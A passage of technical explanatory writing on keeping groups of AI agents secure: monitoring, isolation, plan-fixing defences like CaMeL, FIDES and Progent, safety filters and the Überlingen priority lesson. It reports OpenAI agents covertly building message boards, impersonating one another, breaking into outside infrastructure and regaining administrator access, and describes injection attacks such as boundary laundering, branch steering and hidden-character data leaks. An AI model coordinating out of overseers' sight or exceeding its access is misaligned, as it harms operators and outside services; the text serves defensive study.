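OpenAI reports that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in production can lower a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The results are encouraging but preliminary, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in these experiments could contact each other. If agents can do so, a low rate for single agents may not be low enough, since a single agent founded the main board. If the factor of 100 took the rate from 10% to 0.1%, about ten of 10,000 agents would still attack infrastructure.

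The case is less general because the agents shared a model and a task, and a mixed group might have behaved differently. But many businesses will run hundreds of copies of one model on similar jobs. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards.

There was no outside attacker, but one who could write to the board could easily have impersonated an agent, because anyone could post under any name. One agent did impersonate another by accident and triggered an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, but only 19 had published a key by the end of 13 July, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

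### Separate credentials and storage

The most direct remedy is to give each agent its own credentials and storage, so that no agent can read what another writes. Before July, many of OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package service, which let them set up an earlier message board in May without exploiting any flaw.

Separate credentials alone are not enough to keep agents apart. After heavy agent activity brought down the package service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, erased the old messages and removed the shared credential from new jobs. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents were exchanging messages through the same service in a new way. OpenAI notes that the main model had been in training while the old message board existed. Erasing the board did not remove what the model had learned about using such places. OpenAI eventually removed the service from this environment.

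The operator could instead give each run a private copy of the service and delete it afterwards. This requires extra storage and repeated downloads, which a shared service is meant to avoid. Deletion matters because agents can also affect later runs through what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access.

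### An inventory of writable shared state

To keep agents separate, an operator first needs a list of the ways they could influence each other. With 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs that might do so, so it is more practical to list the places where one agent's action leaves a trace that another can observe. These obviously include file stores and databases, but also caches, logs, job queues and error counters, because a service that looks read-only is in effect writable if it keeps a visible record of requests. For the shop's two teams, the list would include the test runner's temporary files and the length of its queue.

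The operator can test an entry by having one agent write a random marker and checking whether another can find it. This test covers only the places someone thought of. The agents in July used several channels besides the main board, including files on outside services. Once an agent can reach the internet, every public site that accepts text is shared state.

### Monitoring the group

A monitor that checks one agent at a time can miss a connection between agents, because a single message asking for ideas looks harmless. Counting how many agents misbehave at once reveals more. If 100 agents misbehave independently on 1% of days, five or more will misbehave on the same day only about 0.3% of the time, so an operator who sees this has good reason to suspect a common cause or a connection. A circuit breaker could use such a count to pause the whole group. In July, even a crude count would have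 been enough, since agents in separate sandboxes should exchange no messages.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. On 27 June, an alert led responders to agents that were using the package service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them out.

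OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read its agents' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says this system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. The system's designers already knew about this case, however, so the test is little evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of failure. A fast response would still have been valuable, because only 53 agents had posted on the main board after three hours.

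### Different models

Using several models reduces the risk that all agents fail together. Suppose that all copies of a model fail together on 1% of days. With 100 copies of one model, there is a 1% chance each day that all 100 fail. With 50 copies each of two models whose failures are unrelated, that chance drops to 0.01%, but the chance that at least 50 fail rises to about 2%. Diversity therefore helps if the operator can cope with losing half the agents, but is harmful if losing half would be a disaster.

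The models' failures are probably related. Developers train on much of the same text, and two models may encounter the same misleading paper or the same impossible task. If half of each model's failures come from shared causes, the chance that all 100 agents fail is about 0.5%, half of what it was with one model. Using different models also doesn't stop agents from contacting each other. GPT-5.6 Sol joined a message board whose members were mostly copies of another model, though both models came from the same developer and presumably had similar training.

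A different model may be most useful as a monitor, because a copy of the monitored model is likely to accept the same excuses. But a monitor from another developer would still read text the agents wrote, and that text might contain instructions aimed at the monitor.

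## Keeping untrusted data from steering the outer loop

In an ordinary agent loop, text written by strangers influences what the agent does next. Several designs remove this influence by fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. An observation can then fill in a value, such as a number or the body of an email, but it can't change which step comes next. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide for developers, states the rule as planning in a trusted state and then keeping the plan unchanged while it runs.

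Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to set the payment time limit to whatever the newest bug report recommends. The agent plans five steps:

1. Fetch the newest bug report.
2. Extract the recommended limit, in seconds.
3. Set the live site's payment limit to that number.
4. Run a test payment.
5. Email the report to the manager.

In the report, an outsider recommends 30 seconds and says the fraud check must be off for the change to work. An ordinary agent might add a sixth step to switch the check off. Under a fixed plan, the software runs only the five steps, however persuasive the report is.

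### What the agent loses

If $u$ is the owner's request and $o_1,\dots,o_t$ are the observations so far, the model $\pi$ in an ordinary loop chooses each action after reading all of them:

$$a_{t+1} = \pi(u, o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

With a fixed plan, the model writes the plan $p$ from the request alone, and ordinary software works out each action from it:

$$p = \pi(u), \qquad a_{t+1} = p_{t+1}(o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

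The observations still fill in values and may select between branches already in the plan, but they can't change $p$. Control engineers would say the agent now plans in open loop, meaning without feedback, like a heating timer that switches on at six whatever the temperature.

The agent can't respond to anything its plan doesn't cover. For example, if the newest bug report turns out to be about shipping, the agent won't look for the right one unless the plan has a branch for that case.

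*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines which tasks are hindered by keeping untrusted data from steering the outer loop. A task is data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response solve it whatever the data contain. "Copy today's bug reports to the archive" is data-independent if the software can move the files without the model reading them. "Fix the bug that this report describes" is data-dependent, because the right steps depend on the report's text.

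### Six patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to achieve this, at least in part.

| Pattern | In the shop | What hostile text can still do |
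|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading the report | Change the limit or the email's text |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model answers yes or no about each report, and ordinary code counts the answers | Falsify the answer about its own report |
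| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles the report only by a variable's name, and a model without tools reads it | Falsify the value in the variable |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | Falsify values and select existing branches |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has turned it into a database query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

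Context minimisation protects against hostile text in the user's own request, while the other patterns mainly protect against hostile text that tools return. In the map-reduce pattern, one hostile report among 200 can change the count by only one, but an attacker who files 50 reports can change it by 50.

An attacker can still misuse the steps these patterns permit. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an assistant commits to using only the commands for finding and moving files, but an injection could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

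Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications as design exercises, not experiments. For a software-engineering agent, the one closest to the shop, they list only the dual LLM pattern. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees, so they ask which limited agents can be both useful and safe.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known implementation of the code-then-execute pattern. In the shop it would work like this:

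1. A planning model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in restricted Python. It never sees the bug report.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the report and stores the text in a variable.
3. The program passes the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and asks for the recommended number of seconds.
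4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or refuses the call according to the labels on its arguments.

Separating the two models guarantees that hostile text can't add a tool call to the program, a property security engineers call control-flow integrity. The labels and policies deal with attacks on the data. For example, a policy can stop the program from emailing a customer list to an address that came from a bug report.

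According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in the AgentDojo test suite with comparable task performance. Performance fell more in later tests on teams of agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues gave an orchestrator and four subagents 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

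Most of the failures occurred because an agent learned only from a tool's result that it needed another step. In others, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program continued without accounting for the change. CaMeL also needs an exact description of what each tool returns, because the planning model has to write code for results it hasn't seen.

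### From one protected agent to a team

CaMeL's guarantee for single agents doesn't extend to a team of them. Suppose the orchestrator and both subagents in the shop run CaMeL. Subagent A fetches the bug report, and the orchestrator's program stores it in a variable that the orchestrator's planning model never reads. The program then inserts the variable's contents into a message to subagent B, "Apply the change described here: …" B treats the orchestrator as its user, so B's planning model reads the entire message as a trusted instruction and may write a program that switches off the fraud check.

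Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They demonstrated it by asking three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2 to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. A planted database entry contained an instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The first two agents' programs stayed the same, but the third agent's program gained an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker.

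They also prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents has the gap if at least one tool returns untrusted data, because some request leads to a plan that depends on that data. The proof assumes that users can ask for any simple combination of tools. It shows only that such a request exists, not how often an attack would succeed.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The orchestrator would have to send B the instruction "Set the payment limit to the attached number", with the number in a variable that B's planning model can't read. The variable keeps its labels, so B's interpreter can still apply its policies.

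The tests used an extended version of AgentDojo in which a team shares the tools. The table shows the share of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model. CaMeL ran without any policies, so these results measure only the protection of the plan.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
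| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more attacks out of 4,745 than separately protected agents did. However, the attack goals came from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew about boundary laundering would write messages to exploit it. The Slack demonstration is therefore better evidence of the danger than the 0.2% average. The extra protection had only a small effect on performance, lowering success on the maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average and by less than one point for the two strongest models. Most of the total drop in success comes from fixing the plan in advance.

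The proof for multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, where each subagent has one parent. It doesn't cover agents that message each other directly or share files, so it doesn't apply to the improvised message boards in the Hugging Face case.

### Checking every branch in advance

A fixed plan can still contain choices. If a program asks a quarantined model three yes-or-no questions about a hostile report, the attacker can control all three answers and select any of up to eight paths. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity because the planning model wrote every path, but one of them may be harmful in a way nobody noticed.

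Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL's own policies look at one call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule such as "test the site after every change to the payment limit". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, that rule is

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{set limit} \Rightarrow \mathbf{AF}\ \text{run test})$$

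$\mathbf{AG}$ means "at every point on every path", and $\mathbf{AF}$ means "eventually, on every path from here". CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite set of states and transitions, and a tool called a model checker searches for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and tries to repair the program.

This helps against branch steering because the checker examines every path, including any an attacker might select. It can only verify rules someone has specified, and it has no access to values that appear during the run. It also assumes every loop may stop or continue after any round, so it rejects some safe plans.

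The guarantees also depend on the interpreter. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's interpreter, which Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss. Suppose a program sets a variable to "normal" and changes it to "urgent" only if the bug report mentions an emergency. If the report doesn't, the variable may keep its trusted label, even though its value depended on the report. CaMeL also retries failed programs, and the pattern of failures can leak information. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the labelling gap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexibility makes programs hard to analyse, and recommends a simpler language with bounded loops.

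### Information-flow labels

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes but restricts its choices based on what it has read. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was, and only people permitted to read every part may read it. If the owner and the manager may read one document, and the manager and the accountant another, only the manager may read a summary of both.

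The model's context carries labels too. If the shop's agent reads the bug report directly, its context becomes untrusted, and a policy can refuse every later call that changes the live site. FIDES therefore puts the report in a variable. The model can then use it in three ways:

- It can pass the variable to another tool unread.
- It can have a quarantined model extract an answer in a strict format, such as a number or a yes or no. The policy may accept such an answer as safe, because a number can't contain an instruction.
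- It can open the variable and read everything, which may cost it the right to take certain actions.

This preserves more feedback than a fixed plan does. The agent can still revise its plan after reading trusted data, and reading untrusted data limits it only if it then needs a restricted tool.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies. Some attacks succeeded without the policy checks, so hiding text in variables isn't enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o and 16% more using OpenAI's o1, both 2024 models. With the checks off, its extra mechanisms lowered task completion by 6.3%.

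Someone has to label every data source and write the policies. When a policy blocks an action, FIDES tries another plan or halts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a theoretical analysis of such systems, notes that it isn't clear how often FIDES halts.

### Programmable privileges

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) restricts the tool calls themselves. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The shop's policy might allow the agent to set the payment limit to a number between 10 and 60 and to send email to the manager. This approach needs no labels and no change to the agent's internal design.

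A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything else. As the agent learns more, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, then compares the two. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the old policy allows, the new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Any other change needs approval. Until someone approves an expansion, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, even if an injection has deceived the model that writes the policies.

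Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. Task completion hardly changed on either. However, these tests approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the solver's guarantee had no effect, and the low rates show how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. The first policy alone, with no updates, brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5%. When a human reviewed every expansion, the rate fell to zero, and only 6% of updates needed review.

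Shi and colleagues tested Progent on a coordinator with six subagents, applying a single policy to the whole team. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it. A shared policy avoids boundary laundering because it blocks a forbidden call no matter which agent the hostile text influenced. However, it also loses the benefit of giving subagents different permissions.

The solver's check has a weakness because it lets any reduction in permissions take effect without review. If the current policy allows email to anyone, an update that allows email only to the attacker's address counts as a reduction. The attacker gains no new permission, but the agent can no longer write to the manager.

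### A permitted call graph

The hijacking attacks of Triedman and colleagues worked by changing which agents act and in what order. ControlValve, a 2025 design by Jha, Triedman and two co-authors, aims to prevent this. As *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes it, a language model first uses only trusted information to draw up a graph of which agents may call which and write a rule for each connection. During the run, ordinary software checks each call against the graph, and then a language model judges whether the call obeys its connection's rule.

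For a request to summarise a web page, the graph would have no connection to the agent that runs code, so a false error report on the page couldn't cause any code to run. The shop's case is harder because the orchestrator has to call B to change the payment limit, and the hijacked orchestrator makes the same call to switch off the fraud check. The graph allows both, so only the second model's interpretation of the rule can stop the attack.

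The analysis reports no attack rates for ControlValve. Its main criticism is that the model may make the graph or the rules too loose, leaving a gap that lasts the whole task.

### Attacks that a fixed plan permits

An attacker can still use the bug report to recommend the wrong number. If the policy accepts any whole number from 10 to 60, the attacker can choose between 51 values, none of them disastrous. Without a range, the attacker can set the limit to zero and stop all payments. Free text gives the attacker far more options. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a drafted email reply that contains private data encoded in invisible characters, sent to a recipient the user chose.

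Check-to-use races also remain, because a label records where a value came from but not whether it is still true. A fixed program does no planning between steps, which may shorten the gap between check and use but doesn't close it.

A program with a fixed plan can also use up its token budget. If it sends every open bug report to a quarantined model, and an attacker files 10,000 reports that take 2,000 tokens each, the program will use 20 million tokens without deviating from its plan. CaMeLoT's checker won't catch this because it doesn't count the rounds of a loop, so the run still needs a token cap.

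The hardest cases are tasks whose next step depends on untrusted text. In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out whatever a colleague's email lists. The colleague asks for a summary of recent Slack messages, which requires new permissions. One of those messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests reach the agent as text returned by a tool. A system can distinguish them only if someone has specified whose requests to follow and what those people may ask for. These rules don't help if an attacker has taken over the colleague's account.

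### Does every defence open a new way in?

Raghavan and Schneier claim that every proposed solution to prompt injection "introduces new injection vectors". They say that attackers can imitate the delimiters placed around untrusted text, that they can claim priority for their own instructions when a system ranks instructions, and that separate models "double the attack surface".

The claim is well supported for defences that rely on a model to recognise an attack. Shi and colleagues tested three trained detectors on AgentDojo and found that all missed many attacks and raised many false alarms. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* finds a similar flaw in Conseca, where one language model writes security policies for another and the same kinds of attack can deceive the model writing the policies. ControlValve's second check has this weakness too, as does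 Progent when nobody reviews the expansions.

The objection that a second model gives an attacker another target is weaker against CaMeL, because the quarantined model has no tools and the planning model never reads that model's output. A successful injection can therefore only produce a false value. CaMeL's interpreter and Progent's solver don't treat text as instructions, so the wording of an injection can't change what they do.

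Defences outside the model also have weaknesses. CaMeL's retries created a way to leak information that doesn't exist in an agent without CaMeL. CaMeL also assumes that its planning model can trust tool descriptions, so an attacker who can rewrite one can influence the plan before it is fixed. FIDES makes the same assumption. Policies can also be wrong. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey assumes an honest policy author. One study in the survey tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Rules that block everything not explicitly allowed avoid much of this problem, but they can still allow too much.

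Most of these openings also exist in unprotected agents, which trust tool descriptions too and pass hostile text to each other even more easily than CaMeL agents do. An engineer can also permanently close an opening in an interpreter or a message format, as multi-CaMeL does with boundary laundering, whereas attackers can keep trying new wordings against a detector. "Every" is therefore too strong. Architecture can keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions if the agent can plan the task in advance, the interpreter is sound, and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It can't do this when the task is to follow the text.

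Raghavan and Schneier say only that prompt injection might be unsolvable "in today's LLMs", and they describe integrity as an architecture that designers choose, so their position is closer to this one than their claim suggests. None of the designs here makes the model itself immune to prompt injection.

Better models may reduce the need for these restrictions. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, but those attacks didn't adapt to the model's responses. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers could adapt, and every frontier model in it failed to resist some attacks.

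## Supervisors, safety filters and circuit breakers

When an agent's next step has to depend on untrusted text, an operator can still limit how the agent's decisions affect the system it controls. Control engineers often have a component they trust supervise one they can't fully trust. They have to decide which loop may override the other and check whether the overriding loop can act in time.

### Three layers

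Du and Chan favour a design with three layers. A language model supervises a faster conventional controller, and a safety filter checks every command before it takes effect. The language model acts every few seconds or minutes, while the controller, which engineers have proved stable, reacts within milliseconds.

In the online shop, the supervisor might set a target of 60% of capacity for the payment servers during a sale. An ordinary program starts and stops servers to stay near that target, and the filter never lets the number of servers fall below 20. If an attacker uses a web page to convince the supervisor that the shop needs hardly any servers, the program will begin to stop them, but the filter will keep 20 running.

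A filter can also slow the system down before it reaches the limit. Control engineers often do this with a control barrier function, a measure $h$ of the remaining safety margin, which must never fall below zero. For a system that acts in rounds, the rule is

$$h(t+1) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(t), \qquad 0<\alpha\le 1$$

With 30 servers running, the margin is 10. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the filter lets at most 3 servers stop in this round and 2 in the next. If the program issues a command to stop 7, the filter reduces the number to 3, because it makes the smallest correction that satisfies the rule.

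Du and Chan find that formal guarantees get weaker as the model acts more directly on the system. They are strongest when the model only helps to write the controller, because engineers can verify the code before deploying it. If the model supervises an inner control loop, that loop can keep its proven stability. Models that send movement commands straight to a robot, such as RT-2, have essentially no formal guarantees.

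Their design is vulnerable to attack because the supervising model may change limits as well as targets. If the filter enforces the limits the model sets, an attacker who deceives the model can also loosen the filter. The filter therefore needs limits that the model can't change. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) advises against using a language model where a fault requires a reaction within milliseconds.

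### A safety gate in a simulated chemical plant

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested a supervisor with and without a filter on a simulated distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture into two products. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed purity targets for both products, and conventional controllers adjusted the column to meet them. The filter, which Rosenthal calls a gate, copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes forward with the new targets, and checked nine safety constraints. If the copy violated one, the gate kept the last targets it had accepted.

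Without the gate, the model did better than a conventional controller at moving the column to new targets under unusual conditions, with about a third of the accumulated error in the best cases. But its error was about ten times the conventional controller's when holding the column steady against disturbances. Rosenthal recommends the conventional controller for routine regulation and the model only when replanning is needed.

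The gate limited the damage when the model abandoned the required purity. At one operating point, it cut the error of the worst run from 11.46 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for the conventional controller. But the gate checks one proposal at a time, so it intervened only after such failures had begun. Adding one line to the model's prompt reduced the fault from six of ten runs to none of ten. A faulty supervisor is therefore still worth repairing when a filter is in place.

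In 534 of 590 interventions, the cause was that the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so a column that was on target had no margin. The gate at first rejected states that were off by a rounding error of about one part in 100 million, until Rosenthal added a small tolerance. Even then, one operating point where the model behaved well became unusable. Rosenthal also counts 318 harmful proposals that the gate corrected, which must overlap with the 534 if both counts come from the same runs.

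The gate's task was easier than it would be in a real plant, because the gate predicted the behaviour of a simulation by running a copy of the same simulation. A real plant never matches its model exactly. The test also included no attacks. An attacker who could falsify the copy's starting readings could make a dangerous target look safe.

### When a simpler controller takes over

Keeping the last accepted target isn't always safe, because the situation may have changed since the gate accepted it. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, addresses this by pairing a complex controller, which performs well but is too complicated to verify, with a simple, verified safety controller. A decision module, which is also verified, normally passes on the complex controller's commands, but switches to the safety controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. *An Empirical Analysis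 of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

A state is recoverable if the safety controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching rule that lets the complex controller continue only if the system would remain safe with that controller running for one more interval and the safety controller running afterwards. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a cruder rule that works without predicting this. The rule shrinks the set of recoverable states by the furthest the system can move in one time step, and switches to the safety controller as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

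The delay determines how early the switch has to come. Suppose the shop's queue of unprocessed payments must never exceed 1,000. The safety controller starts all spare servers, which takes 20 seconds, and until they are running the queue can grow by up to 20 payments a second. The decision module checks every 5 seconds, and its reading is 5 seconds old. If $v$ is the fastest growth and $d$ the age of the reading, the module has to switch when the reading reaches

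$$Q_{\text{switch}} = Q_{\max} - v\,(T_{\text{start}} + T_{\text{check}} + d) = 1000 - 20\,(20+5+5) = 400$$

In the worst case, a threshold of 400 only just keeps the queue under its limit of 1,000. If the reading is 399, the true queue may already be 499. It would then be 599 at the next check and 999 by the time the servers have started.

If an attacker makes the reading 10 seconds older, the queue can reach about 1,200 before the servers help. The operator could lower the threshold to 200, but then the agent would lose control to the safety controller during ordinary busy periods. Once readings are 25 seconds old, the threshold would have to be zero, and the agent could never be in charge. Time stamps help here too, because they let the decision module switch whenever the reading is too old. An attacker who delays readings can then force the shop onto its safety controller but can't push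 the queue over the limit. A flood of payments that grows the queue faster than 20 a second would still break the guarantee.

Simplex works without identifying why the complex controller is failing. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses it on drones, with the same response to faults and attacks. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller both run in every cycle. If they share a computer with the agent, the agent could disable the protection just by using up the processor's time.

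The decision module also needs a rule for returning control. If it returned control as soon as the queue fell below 400, the two controllers might alternate every few seconds. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the safety controller to run for a minimum time first, so that the system has time to settle.

Recoverable states are easy to find for a queue but hard to find for most systems, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats this difficulty as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. When a system has several controllers, each one's recoverable states depend on what the others do. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) therefore derives a switching rule for each component from stated assumptions about its surroundings.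 A hostile agent could break the assumptions behind another agent's switching rule.

Many software tasks have no simple controller to fall back on. For example, no small verified program can finish repairing a bug. Often the only fallback is to stop, which is safe for an agent reading documents but may be unsafe for one halfway through moving a database.

### Opposite orders at Überlingen

Two safety mechanisms can cause a disaster if nobody has settled which has priority. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The table is based on BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report by Germany's accident investigators, and FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing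 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Air traffic controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew descends | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew descends |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
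| 21:35:19 | | Crew reports the TCAS descent while the controller is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Both crews followed their own procedures. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller's instructions above TCAS, while the Boeing's operator told its crews to obey TCAS even when the controller contradicted it. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down.

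They had no time for such a discussion. The collision came 36 seconds after the TCAS order, and TCAS is designed on the assumption that a crew reaches a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds. At that rate, an aircraft in level flight would have climbed or descended about 775 feet in the remaining 31 seconds, and every ten seconds of hesitation would have reduced that by 250 feet.

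The crews would probably have avoided this collision if both had followed the same rule, whether it gave priority to TCAS or to the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet, and the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it at the time of the actual collision.

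Following TCAS was still the better rule. The controller noticed the danger late. He was alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart, with his telephone and visual collision alert out of service. TCAS had current readings and coordinated its orders to the two aircraft. The BFU concluded that a TCAS order must have the highest priority because TCAS issues one only when other means of separation have failed. It also concluded that a crew must not delay its response by consulting the controller. In March 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted stronger rules on following TCAS orders and never manoeuvring against them. The rules took effect that November.

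Aviation authorities had warnings before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one followed a controller and the other followed TCAS, and nine people were seriously injured. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, was preparing its *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) when the Überlingen collision happened. The bulletin's first case is a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

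Engineers also made TCAS less dependent on crews following its orders. The next version can reverse those orders in more situations, which helps if one crew follows them and the other doesn't.

An agent could face the same conflict if a filter blocks a change and the orchestrator repeats the order. Putting the rule for which one to obey in the agent's prompt would leave the decision to a model that an attacker may have influenced. Developers should write that rule into the software before the run starts.

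### Priority without negotiation

*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) builds priority into the connections between agents. Each language-model agent is responsible for one measured quantity, and fixed selectors combine the agents' requests by taking the smallest or largest value. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes this as resolving conflicts through structural priority rather than negotiation.

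For example, one agent in the shop might request 40 payment servers for speed, while another allows at most 30 to save money. A third agent, responsible for reliability, requires at least 20. The selectors calculate

$$\max\bigl(20,\ \min(40,\,30)\bigr) = 30$$

If an attacker takes over the cost agent and has it allow no servers, the result is still 20 servers, whatever reasons the agent gives, because the reliability agent's selector is outermost and overrides it. An attacker who took over the reliability agent could demand 1,000 servers and get them, so the reliability agent's value should come from a fixed setting or a program that reads no untrusted text.

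Nogueira and Skogestad state that the orchestrator resolves every conflict deterministically, regardless of the model's output. That is clearly true when the orchestrator is a chain of rules, but harder to accept for the version they tried with the language model Claude as the orchestrator. Selectors also can't correct a mistake that all the agents agree on. The only test was a four-day simulation of a dairy barn's ventilation, with a small model deciding every five minutes, so there is little evidence yet about conflicts under attack.

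For the whole shop, a fixed order of authority might look like this:

| Loop | Time to act | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety filter | milliseconds | block or reduce any command | choose goals |
| Safety controller | seconds | take over the servers | return control before the minimum time |
| Language-model supervisor | minutes | change targets within the limits | change the limits |
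| Person | minutes to hours | change the limits, stop the agents | overrule a block during an emergency |

A fast loop gets priority but has only a narrow power, such as refusing a command. A slow loop has broader powers, but its decisions pass through the faster loops below it. In the last entry, the person cannot cancel a block on the spot, despite being responsible for the system, because they would be deciding with old information and little time, as the Zurich controller did. They can still change the limits afterwards, once they have looked at what happened.

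### People as the outermost loop

Many operators instead ask a person to approve each important action. If $N$ agents each make $r$ requests a minute and a review takes $s$ minutes, the operator needs at least

$$R = N\,r\,s$$

reviewers. Twenty agents that each need one 30-second review a minute occupy ten people. Ten aren't quite enough in practice, because they have no spare time to clear a backlog after a busy minute. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, 11 reviewers keep agents waiting 20 seconds on average, and 12 keep them waiting 7 seconds. A longer queue also gives an attacker more time to change the state that the person is about to approve.

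The operator therefore has to decide which actions must wait and which a person can review later. In the shop, the division might be:

| Action | Can the shop undo it? | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a separate copy | yes | before the merge |
| Set the payment limit between 10 and 60 seconds | yes, though some payments may fail meanwhile | afterwards |
| Email a customer | not once it has gone out | during a ten-minute hold |
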